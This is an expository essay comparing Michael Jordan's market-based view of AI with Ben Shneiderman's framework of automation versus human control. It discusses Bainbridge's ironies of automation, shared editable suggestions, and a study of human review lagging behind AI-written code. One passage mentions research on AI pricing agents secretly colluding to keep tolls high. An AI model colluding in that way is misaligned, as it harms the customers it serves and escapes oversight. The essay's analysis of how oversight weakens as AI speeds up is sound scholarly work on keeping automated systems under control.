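| Arrangement | Drivers on A | Minutes on A | Minutes on B | Average |
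|---|---|---|---|---|
| App sends everyone to A | 100 | 70 | – | 70 |
| Drivers choose freely | 60 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Best split | 30 | 35 | 50 | 45.5 |

Drivers who can see the current times will switch to B until both roads take 50 minutes, which happens with 60 drivers on A. Nobody can then gain by switching, but the drivers might as well not have road A at all. The total time is

*x*(20 + 0.5*x*) + 50(100 − *x*) = 5,000 − 30*x* + 0.5*x*²,

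which is smallest when *x* is 30. That split will not last if the road is free, because the drivers on B can see that A is 15 minutes faster. A charge worth 15 minutes removes their reason to switch. It also equals the harm an extra driver does, which is half a minute's delay to each of the 30 drivers already on A.

If everyone values time equally, the charge alone makes no driver better off than under free choice. Drivers on A spend 35 minutes and pay the equivalent of another 15, while those on B still spend 50. The entire gain is the revenue, which is worth 450 minutes, or 4.5 minutes per driver if it is returned to them.

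The case for a price is stronger when some drivers are in more of a hurry than others. Suppose 30 drivers would pay $1 to save a minute and the other 70 would pay 20 cents. An app that picked 30 drivers at random for road A would achieve the best average time, but only about nine of them would be in a hurry. A $5 toll on road A does better because only the 30 hurried drivers would pay it. The 15 minutes saved are worth $15 to each of them and $3 to anyone else. Each hurried driver is $10 better off than under free choice, and nobody is worse off.

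To assign those drivers correctly without a toll, the app would have to know who was in a hurry. Jordan said technology companies assume, as they do in advertising, that the computer should work out what people want by gathering data about them. He called this "absurd" for most decisions, because preferences depend on the details of the moment. He also thought gathering enough data to infer them would come uncomfortably close to people's private thoughts. He preferred a two-way market, in which each side can see and choose the other. Stretches of road would bid for drivers, who would decide on the spot how much a faster trip was worth. Restaurants and diners would find each other through recommendation systems that work in both directions.

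Jordan's claim that companies cannot know enough is weaker now, since an assistant that can read someone's calendar and boarding pass could make a good guess about whether they are in a hurry. Horvitz's LookOut made similar guesses from emails in 1999. But better guesses require more information about the user, so the privacy objection remains. Jordan's argument also depends on prices discouraging false answers. If the app asked who was in a hurry, every driver would have a reason to say yes, whereas a toll makes a false answer expensive.

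### Is a market intelligent?

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), an article in *Science*, offers a rival account that treats markets as social technologies and contrasts them with intelligent agents. People and other animals build models of a changing world, revise them as evidence comes in, and set themselves new goals, but a market does none of this without people. For example, if the onion harvest fails, the price of onions rises, but a cook has to think of using leeks instead.

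McCord, however, asked what else could guide researchers, and a market can do that without having a mind. A guide need only solve a hard problem by methods that engineers can copy. The toll meets that standard because it sorts drivers by urgency even though nobody knows how urgent each trip is. Markets are a model for a much narrower range of problems than the brain is. They allocate scarce things and bring together scattered information, but they offer little guidance to someone who wants a machine to read scans or prove theorems. Jordan therefore found a second model for some research problems, while the brain remains the obvious model for others.

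Markets can also fail at what they are supposed to do. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* points out that prices may leave out harms such as carbon emissions, and that correcting those prices with a carbon tax takes state action. People who live beside road A, for example, breathe the exhaust but have no part in any of the bargains.

Another difficulty is that a driver's willingness to pay depends on wealth as well as urgency, so a rich driver with time to spare may outbid a poor one who is about to miss a flight. But Jordan said that drivers would spend "some currency", which need not be money. The app could give everyone the same number of credits each month, forbid their sale, and let drivers save them for urgent trips. This would be much closer to equality of opportunity.

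It also matters who owns the toll. An owner seeking the most revenue would charge just under $15 instead of $5. The same 30 drivers would use road A and the average time would not change, but the owner would keep nearly all of the gain.

Jordan conceded that markets are no panacea and need regulation, which takes time and experience to get right. He compared market forces to gravity, which makes bridges fall down but which no civil engineer can ignore. The comparison supports studying incentives, since people respond to them whether or not a designer has planned for it. It is less helpful on regulation, because people can lobby to change the rules of a market but can't change gravity. The owner of a toll road, for example, can lobby for rules that keep the toll at $15.

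### Jordan's collectivist view of AI

Jordan returned to these ideas in later work. In Center for Data Innovation's *5 Qs for Dr. Michael I. Jordan* (2020), he said AI needed more from microeconomics and market design. In a talk abstract reproduced by New Savanna (2023), he located intelligence as much in the system as in individual agents. In the slides for another talk that year, Jordan (2023) described autonomy as mostly a "look, Ma, no hands" aspiration that should be "a secondary goal at best", given its dangers. This sounds harsher than his 2018 essay, where he wanted a medical network to run without detailed human oversight. The two positions are compatible if he objects to autonomy as a goal but accepts it as a feature of some well-designed systems.

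*A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI* (Jordan, 2025) extended the argument to language models. A model may seem like a single person, but its answers draw on the writing of a vast number of people, so Jordan thinks it equally valid to compare it to a culture. This is close to Donoho's idea of recycled intelligence, but more favourable. The comparison to a culture fits what a model learns from human text better than what it learns from scored attempts, a distinction Jordan had drawn for AlphaGo.

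People whose work is used to make a model may ask what they get in return. Search engines sent readers to the writers whose pages they used, but a chatbot gives the answer itself, so fewer readers reach the writers. Jordan wants markets that connect producers with people who will pay them. His example is United Masters, a music company on whose board he sits. Its system matches songs to listeners and to brands that need music. When a brand uses a song, the artist gets paid at once, and other brands can see how the audience reacts and approach the artist. Over 1.5 million musicians have signed up. Jordan calls this an AI system that has created jobs, but he gives no figures for what the musicians earn, and the number of sign-ups doesn't show how many of them have jobs as a result.

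The paper's more technical examples concern people who know things they would rather hide. A well-designed contract can solve this problem, whereas collecting a larger sample does not. Suppose suppliers know which of their products are poor and a buyer does not. In an example with invented figures, a poor product passes the buyer's trial 5 per cent of the time and a good one 80 per cent. For every dollar a supplier stakes, the buyer pays $20 if the product passes and nothing if it fails. A poor product returns 0.05 × $20 = $1 on average, so the supplier makes no profit by entering it, while a good product returns $16. If the payout were $30, a poor product would return $1.50 on average, and suppliers could expect to profit from entering poor products.

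Statisticians call a quantity like this payout an e-value because its average is at most one when the product is poor. Jordan and his co-authors proved that contracts for this kind of testing give suppliers the right incentives if and only if the options on offer can be expressed as e-values. As with the road toll, the buyer never has to find out what the supplier knows.

Another method in the paper, prediction-powered inference, applies directly to the ultrasound case. It corrects a large model's estimates with measurements from the place where they will be used. If the model's average predicted risk for a clinic's patients is 5 per cent, but its predictions average 4 percentage points too high in a representative sample with confirmed diagnoses, the corrected estimate is 1 per cent. The method also gives a margin of error that is valid under standard statistical assumptions. Jordan adds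 that suppliers of predictions have less reason to bias them when they know the recipient will check.

He accepts that some markets may fail. In one of his examples, a lending platform covers its costs by selling customers' data, and customers may leave because they lose privacy and get nothing for it. The platform can blur the data before selling it, which attracts customers but lowers the price buyers will pay. Whether the business survives depends on how much each side values privacy, accuracy and the service.

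Jordan also moved towards two of his 2019 critics. He acknowledged that researchers in human–computer interaction would recognise their own work in what he was promoting, which partly answers Grosz's complaint. He included behavioural economics, the study of how people actually make economic decisions, in his research agenda, and cited Lo's work with Thomas Brennan on how mice search for food. If a maze has food on the left twice as often as on the right, a mouse would do best to go left every time, but real mice go left only about two-thirds of the time. If every mouse went left, the food on the right would go to waste, so evolution may have favoured the habit because it serves the group. A designer who corrected each individual's apparent lapses could therefore leave everyone worse off.

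Jordan acknowledges that the programme has far to go. Chemical and electrical engineers could build on the equations of physics, he writes, but AI has nothing equivalent: "We are winging it." His evidence is mostly theorems about simplified markets and the experience of one company he is involved in, and none of it comes from anything like the medical network he described in 2018.

### When the traders are AI agents

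In Jordan's markets many of the participants are machines, and economists have begun to study markets in which AI agents trade with one another. A simple precursor was the program from Maes's group that sold a student's CD within limits the student had set. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) cites older research on incentives inside firms and newer work on algorithmic pricing and on secret collusion between AI agents. Collusion would undermine the toll market. If several roads led to the airport, competition between their owners would keep tolls down, but pricing agents that learned to cooperate could keep tolls high without any person agreeing to it.

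Agents acting for the drivers would bring back the problem Jordan wanted prices to solve. Few people will bid on every stretch of road themselves, so a driver would probably leave the bidding to an assistant, which would have to guess how much of a hurry the driver was in. The guess might at least stay on the driver's own phone, where the company running the market couldn't see it. But the toll shows what drivers want only if the assistant guesses well and bids in the driver's interest.

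## Ben Shneiderman's framework: rating automation and human control separately

In his 2020 paper, Shneiderman argued that a system can have high levels of both human control and automation, although designers had long treated them as opposite ends of a single scale. Many engineers would say that a driver who lets an assistant bid for a place on a toll road loses some control over that decision. On Shneiderman's view, a driver who can see, cap and cancel the bids may have more say over the journey than someone stuck in traffic on a free road.

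### The single line

The best-known version of the line comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), which reviewed how people could work the arms and sensors of undersea vehicles from a distance, with computers doing part of the job. Later researchers applied its ten levels of automation far more widely. The right-hand column below shows what each level leaves to the person.

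| Level | What the computer does | What the person keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Every decision and action |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | A choice among all of them |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | A choice among those few |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Freedom to ignore it |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approval |
| 6 | Acts after allowing a short time for a veto | A brief veto |
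| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Knowledge of what happened |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | An answer on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | Whatever the computer reports |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | Nothing |

On Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale, almost every step up in automation takes some control away from the person. Because this trade-off is built into the definitions, the scale has no place for a system that does more of the work and also gives its user more control. The scale is also based on the assumption that the computer proposes and the person responds. In a lift, the passenger chooses a floor and the machine responds, and none of the ten levels describes this well.

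In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens refined the scale by dividing a task into four stages, each with its own rating: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A program that reads medical scans, for example, might handle only the first two stages and leave the diagnosis and treatment to a doctor. Within each stage, a higher rating still meant a smaller role for the person. Shneiderman thought the refined scale still implied that full automation was the goal. That criticism seems too harsh, because a designer can use the four stages to decide where automation should stop. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than anyone expected.

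The engineers' association SAE made the same assumption about self-driving cars. In Shneiderman's summary of its six levels, the driver does everything at level 0. At level 1, the car can take over one function, such as steering. At level 2, the driver can take both hands off the wheel and a foot off the pedal. At level 3, the driver hands safety-critical functions to the car under certain conditions, and at level 4, the car performs all of them in certain areas and weather. At level 5, the car matches a human driver everywhere. These levels measure how much of the driver's job the car has taken over. A car's level doesn't rise when it gains a feature such as collision avoidance, which slows the car when it gets too close to the one in front but leaves the driver in charge of the journey.

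Shneiderman once thought the same way. According to the slides for his October 2021 talk, *Human-Centered AI* (Shneiderman, 2021), the first edition of his textbook *Designing the User Interface* (1986) advised "balancing automation & human control" and drew them as a single line. The sixth edition (2016) instead advised ensuring human control while increasing automation.

### The chart

Shneiderman instead proposes a chart with automation on the horizontal axis and human control on the vertical. He calls the approach human-centered AI (HCAI).

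| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | Bicycle, piano | Lift, digital camera |
| **Low human control** | Clock, mousetrap, land mine | Airbag, pacemaker |

The chart has no units, so placing a device on it is a matter of judgment. Shneiderman called for research into objective measures of control and autonomy.

Simple devices that work without human involvement, such as clocks and mousetraps, go in the bottom left. Land mines also belong there and show that a crude machine can be as dangerous as a sophisticated one if nobody controls it after setting it.

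Devices in the bottom right have to act faster than people can. Nobody could trigger an airbag in time during a collision, and a patient whose heart has stopped can't operate a defibrillator. Shneiderman also puts predictable tasks here, such as changing gear in an automatic car. Because people can't step in when something goes wrong, he wants makers to design these devices with extreme care, test them extensively and monitor them in use.

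In 2020 Shneiderman included defensive weapons in this group. A year later, in his essay "Human-Centered AI" in *Issues in Science and Technology*, he wrote that no weapons system should be fully autonomous, even where the case for autonomy in defence is strong. The two statements are hard to reconcile for a weapon that must fire within a second or two, because people could decide when to switch it on but could not control each shot.

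The top-left quadrant is for activities people want to do themselves. A machine could play the piano more accurately than a beginner, but the beginner wants to learn to play. Shneiderman also gives baking and playing with children as examples, and accepts that people may use computers for training or review. More automation would not improve these activities, because the satisfaction comes from doing them.

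Shneiderman thinks designers should "often, but not always" aim for the top right, where automation and human control are both high. A phone camera sets the aperture, focuses and corrects for shaking hands, while the user frames the picture and decides when to take it. If the camera focuses on a bush instead of the person behind it, the user can touch the person on the screen. Shneiderman thinks complex and poorly understood tasks need this combination most, because their circumstances vary and require creative decisions.

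A system's position on the chart can change. Shneiderman expects computers to take more control of tasks as their surroundings become standardised, as in lift shafts, although he also uses the lift as an example of high human control. He places 1980 cars at modest automation and high human control, and 2020 self-driving cars at high automation but inadequate human control. He hopes that cars will be high on both by 2040. Regional centres like those for air traffic would oversee thousands of cars, track near misses and adjust speeds to suit the weather. Much of the control would then pass from drivers to the centres' staff, so "human control" on the chart need not mean control by the person using the machine.

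The right combination of automation and human control also depends on the consequences of a mistake. A bad film recommendation wastes an evening. With medical or financial advice, a professional often has time to question the program's recommendation or ask a colleague. After a sudden crash caused by trading algorithms, market managers can often repair the damage if they have good records of the trades. In a car or an aircraft, the system may have to act at once, and the result may be irreversible.

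### Excessive automation and excessive control

Shneiderman shaded two areas at the edges of the chart as dangerous. One is excessive automation, and his main example is the Boeing 737 MAX airliner, two of which crashed. The plane's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) software could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on a single sensor, which measured the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. According to Shneiderman, the designers believed the system could not fail, so they left it out of the user manual, and pilots had no training in overriding it.

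A second sensor could have made MCAS more reliable without giving the pilots more control, while describing the system in the manual and training pilots on it in a simulator would have given them more control without changing the software. The case therefore supports rating automation and human control separately. Low human control is acceptable in an airbag because nobody can react quickly enough to do its job, but it was not acceptable in MCAS because pilots who knew about the system might have switched it off.

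Another of Shneiderman's examples, from his Issues in Science and Technology essay, is a fatal crash in 2016 in which a Tesla failed to distinguish a white truck from the sky and drove into it. The US National Transportation Safety Board later warned against adding automation "because we can" without considering the people who will use it. Shneiderman also blamed the name "Autopilot", which suggests that the car can do more than it can, and a design that let drivers ignore warnings to watch the road. These faults made it harder for people to judge when they needed to take over.

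Excessive human control, at the other edge, lets people make deadly mistakes that a machine could have prevented. The usual remedy is an interlock, a device that blocks an action under certain conditions. Some cars won't start until the driver passes a breath test. Train control systems stop drivers from taking curves too fast. A pilot can engage reverse thrust only when a gauge in the landing gear shows that the aircraft is on the ground. A self-cleaning oven stays locked while it is hotter than 600°F (about 315°C). Programmers similarly make software reject numbers outside a sensible range.

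These examples show that Shneiderman's "human-centered" approach does not always give people the final decision. He regards many "human mistakes" as failures of design. But he admits that a bad interlock, such as one that locks a car's doors too often, is a nuisance.

### Four designs for pain relief

Shneiderman illustrates how the chart can guide a design with a device that gives morphine or a similar drug to patients who are recovering from surgery or severely ill. A plain drip belongs in the bottom left because it delivers a fixed amount at regular intervals, regardless of how much pain the patient is in.

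A device in the bottom-right quadrant would choose the doses itself, based on the time of day, the patient's activity and readings from body sensors. It could respond to changes that a plain drip cannot. But those sensors do not measure the patient's pain, which is the most important information for choosing a dose.

In the top left, the patient squeezes a trigger to get a dose. Only the patient knows how much pain they feel, but someone in severe pain might take too much. An interlock blocks further doses for a set period, typically 6 to 10 minutes, and limits the total over one to four hours. The lockout spaces out the doses, but a 6-minute lockout alone would still allow ten an hour, or 40 in four hours. If the hospital also set a hypothetical limit of 20 doses in four hours, a patient who squeezed the trigger at every opportunity would reach it in just under two hours.

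Hospitals already use devices of this kind. Shneiderman cites evidence that they are safe and effective when they are well designed and managed, although young and old patients can have problems with them.

His design for the top right keeps the trigger but uses sensors and machine learning to choose a dose that suits the patient and the disease. It prevents overdoses and explains to patients how the device works and why limits on the drug matter. A hospital control centre monitors hundreds of devices, handles power cuts and other failures, and collects data to improve the next model.

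The chart is useful here because it separates the patient's knowledge of the pain from the machine's ability to calculate a dose. However, the patient in the top-right design no longer chooses the dose size, and so may have less control than before. Shneiderman proposes this design but reports no trial of it.

### Principles for keeping people in control

A position on the chart does not tell a designer what to put on the screen. For that Shneiderman offers what he calls the Prometheus Principles, after the Greek god who gave people fire:

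- consistent interfaces, so that users can form, express and revise their intentions
- a continuous display of the relevant objects and actions
- actions that are quick, reversible and taken in small steps
- informative feedback on every action
- indicators of progress
- a report when the task is complete.

Most of this comes from the direct manipulation Shneiderman defended against Maes in 1997. He adds that the same rules let people stay in charge of machines that do far more for them.

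He again uses the lift as an example. A passenger presses a button, which lights up, and a display shows which floor the lift has reached. Inside, the passenger presses another button to choose a floor, which also lights up, and a tone sounds on arrival. The machinery coordinates several lifts, keeps the doors shut between floors and has triply redundant protection against a fall. Firefighters can override the normal program.

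Some actions, such as giving a dose of morphine, can't be reversed, so a pain-relief device has to give small doses and pause after each one to let the drug take effect. Shneiderman accepts that applying his principles usually involves trade-offs, and he wants designers to test the results and experts to keep monitoring them.

He also wants to reduce the need for explanations. If a bank's program refuses a mortgage and then generates a report of the reasons, the applicant learns what went wrong only after the refusal. In his 2021 slides Shneiderman contrasted such reports with interactive displays that people can explore beforehand. An applicant could try a smaller loan or a larger deposit and see what difference it made. This would prevent some unpleasant surprises, though applicants would still need a way to challenge unfair decisions.

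### Reliable, safe and trustworthy

Even a well-designed control panel is of little use if the software behind it is faulty or the company hides its failures. Shneiderman therefore wants systems to be reliable, safe and trustworthy, and he makes each term specific by linking it to the people responsible for that quality.

Engineering teams make a system *reliable* by testing it against accepted benchmarks, checking the data for errors and bias as circumstances change, and keeping audit trails, or detailed records of what the system did. Shneiderman models these trails on the flight recorder, which lets investigators reconstruct an accident. In the *Issues in Science and Technology* essay, he proposed putting an equivalent in every robot.

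Managers make a system *safe* by committing themselves to safety, inviting staff to report problems, reviewing near misses and publishing reports of failures. *Trustworthy* refers to independent oversight by regulators, insurers, auditors, professional bodies and certifying organisations. Shneiderman prefers "trustworthy" to "trusted" because people sometimes trust systems that don't deserve it.

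For the pain-relief device, the engineers would record every dose, the hospital would encourage nurses to report near misses, and a regulator would assess the device before patients used it. If a patient came to harm, investigators could find out whether the trigger, the software or the hospital's procedures had failed. This addresses Shneiderman's old complaint that talk of autonomous machines lets people avoid blame.

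Aviation is Shneiderman's favourite model for all three kinds of practice, but it is also the source of his best-known example of failure, the 737 MAX. An experienced manufacturer built the plane, and the Federal Aviation Administration, one of the oversight bodies he names, certified it. Such institutions can prevent these failures only if they find out about systems such as MCAS and understand what they can do.

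### Emulating people and making useful things

In a companion paper of 2020, which he summarises on his page about the book, Shneiderman argued that many researchers still pursue autonomy, even when better designs are available, because they confuse two goals of AI research. One is to understand and emulate human behaviour, and the other is to develop useful applications. He considers both valuable, but thinks designers go wrong when they apply lessons from emulation to products. Someone who has spent years making a machine behave like a person may assume that a good product should do so too, when its users would prefer something predictable that they can control.

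Jordan had also separated imitating people from other aims, but he was concerned with large systems, while Shneiderman focused more on the form of individual products. Shneiderman also claimed to have settled the old debate between artificial intelligence and intelligence augmentation, because designers could put AI methods inside tools that extend people's abilities. He compared it to a debate about "iron horses vs horses".

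His 2022 book, *Human-Centered AI*, sets out four pairs of design metaphors, as HFES's *Book Review* (2022) describes. HFES is a professional society for human factors, the study of how people work with machines. In each pair Shneiderman prefers the second:

| Metaphor from emulation | His alternative | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent agent | Supertool | Spelling correction, camera controls, route planning |
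| Teammate | Tele-bot | Mars rovers, surgical robots |
| Assured autonomy | Control centre | Hospital monitoring rooms |
| Social robot | Active appliance | Dishwashers, thermostats |

A supertool is software that greatly extends what its user can do, and a tele-bot is a machine that a person directs from a distance. The da Vinci surgical robot makes finer movements than a hand can, but a surgeon guides its instruments from a console. Radio signals take minutes to reach Mars, so people on Earth can't steer a rover moment by moment, but they can decide where it goes and what it examines.

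The metaphors can lead to different products. In the Issues in Science and Technology essay, Shneiderman gives the example of older people who find it hard to clear the table. A conventional AI approach might be to build a robot that carries the plates to the kitchen. He suggests a small dishwasher built into or beside the table, so they can slide the plates in themselves. The dishwasher is simpler and leaves them something to do, though it would not help someone who can't lift a plate.

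The four pairs classify products less neatly. HFES notes considerable overlap between them, and Shneiderman's own slides list the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, and the implanted pacemaker as active appliances, though both work without human intervention. He objects here mainly to presenting a machine as a person, and the Roomba is not presented as one.

He rejects the term "teammate" for the same reason. Teammates share responsibility, but only people can answer for what a computer does. Xu (2026), who works in the same field, instead argues in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* that AI systems can be both tools and collaborators, provided people keep the final authority.

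The book was less novel to human factors specialists than to computer scientists. The HFES reviewer welcomed Shneiderman as a "kindred spirit" but wrote that human factors researchers had been making many of his points for 40 years, and wished he had cited more of their recent work. The reviewer also thought that some later material, such as the chapters on investigating accidents, had little to do with AI in particular. That description is fair, but it isn't much of an objection, because Shneiderman thinks AI needs the ordinary safety practices of other industries.

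When a *New York Times* article in May 2020 portrayed Shneiderman as a critic of AI, he replied that he was "really an advocate" of human–computer interaction and visualization, according to the University of Maryland's *Shneiderman Proposes Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*. He was sharper in the Issues in Science and Technology essay, where he called it dangerous to start a design from machine autonomy and argued that learning algorithms fail in new situations because they lack common sense and higher cognition. That second argument has weakened as machines have improved at reasoning.

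### Heer's shared representations

Jeffrey Heer, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, had a similar aim and a more specific method. In *Agency plus automation*, Heer (2019) complained that enthusiasts for automation were often too optimistic and overlooked the human labour behind supposedly automated services. Dan Cohen reported in his newsletter that Shneiderman had referred him to Heer's paper for examples of high automation with high control, including an interface for professional translators.

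Heer proposed that people and programs work on a shared representation of the task, supported by models that predict people's abilities and likely actions. In his notes on the paper, Andy Matuschak describes this as a common form for possible actions, which either the person or the machine can create. The machine can suggest an action for the person to adopt or change, and it can interpret the person's own actions in the same terms.

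Suppose someone is cleaning up a table with a column of full names. She highlights a surname, and the program suggests "split this column at the first space". She notices that this would split "Mary Ann Smith" incorrectly and changes "first" to "last". The program then applies the corrected step to 10,000 rows. It has done nearly all the work, but she could read its plan and fix the mistake by changing one word. If the program had just returned a finished table, it would have done as much of the work, but she might never have found the error.

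Horvitz's LookOut had done something similar by putting a proposed appointment into the user's calendar, where the user could change it. Heer turned this into a general method, and Shneiderman credits him with applying it to cleaning data, exploring data visually and translating. Heer's method also helps illustrate the top right of Shneiderman's chart, since the program can make any number of proposals and the user keeps control by being able to change each one.

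Heer was less willing to say that the trade-off had disappeared. In the slides for an earlier talk, *Agency + Automation* (Heer, 2018), he still wrote of "balancing automation and control", close to a phrase Shneiderman used in 1986 and later dropped. He listed problems on both sides. Automation can be inaccurate and can weaken people's expertise and critical engagement. Users may express their intentions ambiguously, make biased judgments, or give too much weight to what is in front of them because they can't see the whole, and they can't process very large amounts of data by hand. Interlocks prevent a few dangerous actions but don't address most of these weaknesses. A program that suggests a better option may help with them.

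Shared representations work only if the user can tell a good suggestion from a bad one. A professional translator can usually judge a suggested sentence, and the woman with the table of names could judge the suggestions she was given because she knew how names work. A patient in pain could read the dose a machine proposed but would have no way of knowing whether it was safe.

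## Whether automation and human control can both be high

Shneiderman's claim that automation and human control can rise together depends on what control means. He would say that a patient who decides when to ask for pain relief has high control, even if the patient can't judge the proposed dose. Someone who thinks control means choosing the dose would say the patient has low control. Shneiderman's chart has no units, so it can't be used to decide between these meanings.

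### What the two axes measure

If control means the share of decisions a person makes, then more automation means less human control, much as on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. A machine that makes 90 out of 100 decisions leaves ten for the person, and each further decision it takes over lowers the person's share.

Control can also mean how far the result depends on what a person wants. A lift automates nearly every decision on a journey, but a passenger who presses 7 instead of 3 gets out on the seventh floor. Someone with a bad knee who takes the stairs makes every decision and may have to give up at the third floor. In this sense automation can increase control, as it does in Shneiderman's best examples.

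A lift is an easy example of high automation combined with high human control, because it can go to only a few places and the passenger can see at once whether it has gone to the right one. A program that reorganises a company's accounts could produce countless different results, and its user might need weeks to find out what it had done. So although automation and control can both be high, a designer may not always be able to raise one without lowering the other.

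Later researchers have tried to define human control more precisely. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, review work on "meaningful human control", an idea from debates about autonomous weapons. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for it. The process leading to an action must respond to the reasons for and against it, and somebody must own the process. Liu and Xu also want people to set a system's goals and keep the final say over crucial choices. But they admit that the term has no universally accepted definition and that experts disagree about how to apply it.

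*On some foundational aspects of human centered Artificial Intelligence* (Serafini, Barbosa and colleagues, 2021) defines a human-centered agent more technically, as one that has explicit goals and is never fully autonomous, because people can always intervene. Such an agent must therefore be able to detect when a person wants to interrupt it. An engineer can test for that ability, but the result is yes or no, so it doesn't measure the degree of human control, which is the vertical axis of Shneiderman's framework.

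Studies of strong user control are also scarce. In their review *From Explainable to Interactive AI*, Raees, Meijerink and colleagues (2024) found only a handful of studies that let users change how the AI itself worked. They found that recent work on active interaction was mostly in low-risk fields such as education, leisure and sport, with much less in life-critical systems, where Shneiderman thought his goals mattered most.

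### Setting aims, approving actions and stopping

When automation and human control are not placed on a single scale, it helps to specify what a person in control can do. They may set the machine's aims, approve each of its actions, or stop it and undo its actions. Speed affects these powers very differently, as an example with invented figures shows.

Suppose a program issues refunds for a shop, and a reviewer needs 3 minutes to check each one. One refund in 100 is wrong. The reviewer spots every error in the refunds they check, and picks refunds at random when they can't check them all.

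| | 20 refunds an hour | 400 refunds an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds checked | 20 (100%) | 20 (5%) |
| Errors made | 0.2 | 4 |
| Errors caught | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Errors missed | 0 | 3.8 |

The reviewer is just as busy at the higher speed and still catches one error every five hours, so they might not notice from their own work that anything had changed. If the program takes *n* actions an hour and the reviewer can check only *c* of them, the reviewer misses *e*(*n* − *c*) errors an hour, where *e* is the fraction of actions that are wrong. To approve all 400 refunds an hour, the shop would need 20 reviewers, or one who could decide in nine seconds.

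The number of cases has less effect on people's ability to set the program's aims. A rule against refunds above $100 covers 400 cases an hour as easily as 20, although somebody has to think of the rule beforehand. One person can also still switch the program off, but if it takes half an hour to notice a fault, the program will have issued 200 refunds instead of ten.

Approving actions in advance takes work for every action, while reversing mistakes takes work only for the errors. If customers report all 3.8 missed errors and each takes 3 minutes to fix, the repairs take about 11 minutes for each hour's refunds. Checking the other 380 refunds in advance would take 19 hours. This is a strong argument for Shneiderman's principle that actions should be reversible. It fails for actions that can't be reversed, such as giving a dose of morphine, and for errors that nobody reports, such as a refund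 that is too generous.

The shop could also choose more carefully what to check. Liu and Xu propose letting AI decide low-risk matters alone, requiring human supervision for moderate risks, and leaving high-risk decisions to people. If only 5 per cent of the refunds were high-risk, one reviewer could check them all. But with 400 refunds an hour, another program would probably have to do the sorting, and the reviewer would never see the high-risk cases it missed. Anthropic already relies on this kind of sorting to monitor its own agents. Liu and Xu class content moderation as a moderate risk that requires human supervision, but nobody could approve every decision on a large platform, so supervision would have to be weaker, such as checking samples.

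### Bainbridge on attention and lost skill

A real reviewer would do worse than the one in the refund example, because people miss errors in what they check. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Bainbridge pointed out that designers who regard operators as unreliable try to remove them, then leave them whatever tasks the designers couldn't automate, usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

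People are bad at monitoring automated systems. Bainbridge cited studies showing that even highly motivated people can't maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Checking a refund takes more thought than watching a dial, so the half-hour limit may not apply. Still, a reviewer who finds one error every five hours has little reason to expect the next refund to be wrong.

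Taking over is also difficult because skills fade without practice, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may no longer be good at manual control. The operator also lacks a feel for the plant's current state. Workers who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get this feel, but an emergency leaves no time for that. Bainbridge reported concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

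Lisanne Bainbridge thought some people who supervise automated systems had "an impossible task". If a company installs a computer because human judgment isn't good enough, the supervisor has no good basis for overruling it. If the computer considers more factors than a person can, and works faster, the supervisor also can't check it as it works, and can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable.

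Bainbridge suggested remedies, most of which have drawbacks. Operators could run the plant by hand for part of each shift or practise on simulators. The plant could shut itself down where stopping is simple and cheap. If people had to follow the computer's decisions in detail, it would have to use methods and a speed they could follow, even if these were less efficient. Heer's editable suggestions follow similar logic, and for fast or complicated tasks they would bring back the trade-off between automation and control.

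Shneiderman cited Bainbridge among the critics of autonomy, and conceded that loss of skill and the difficulty of staying vigilant remained unsolved. Bainbridge's argument also counts against some of his designs. Staff in a hospital control centre who watch hundreds of pain-relief devices have the kind of job she described. A photographer, by contrast, chooses and judges every picture, and so keeps practising the part of the work that the camera does not automate.

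### Review at one software company

Software development offers an unusually good record of how human approval changes as machines speed up. Programmers submit changes to shared code as pull requests, which colleagues can review before the changes take effect. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

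Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. AI probably didn't cause all of the increase. He and colleagues compared developers' output before and after they started using AI, allowing for company-wide changes, and estimated that AI raised output by a factor of about 1.46. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt the tools and other methods gave smaller estimates.

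The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but its pool of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. Review changed considerably:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. This is close to the refund example, in which the amount of careful checking stays constant while the work grows. Reviewers may have read the code they approved without comment, but these approvals leave no evidence of it.

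The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly, and in the two weeks after merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. The company still set the aims and could undo mistakes, so it may have lost little by approving less. But measuring reversals and bug fixes could miss security holes or code that nobody understands well enough to maintain. He and colleagues conclude only that quality didn't suddenly drop.

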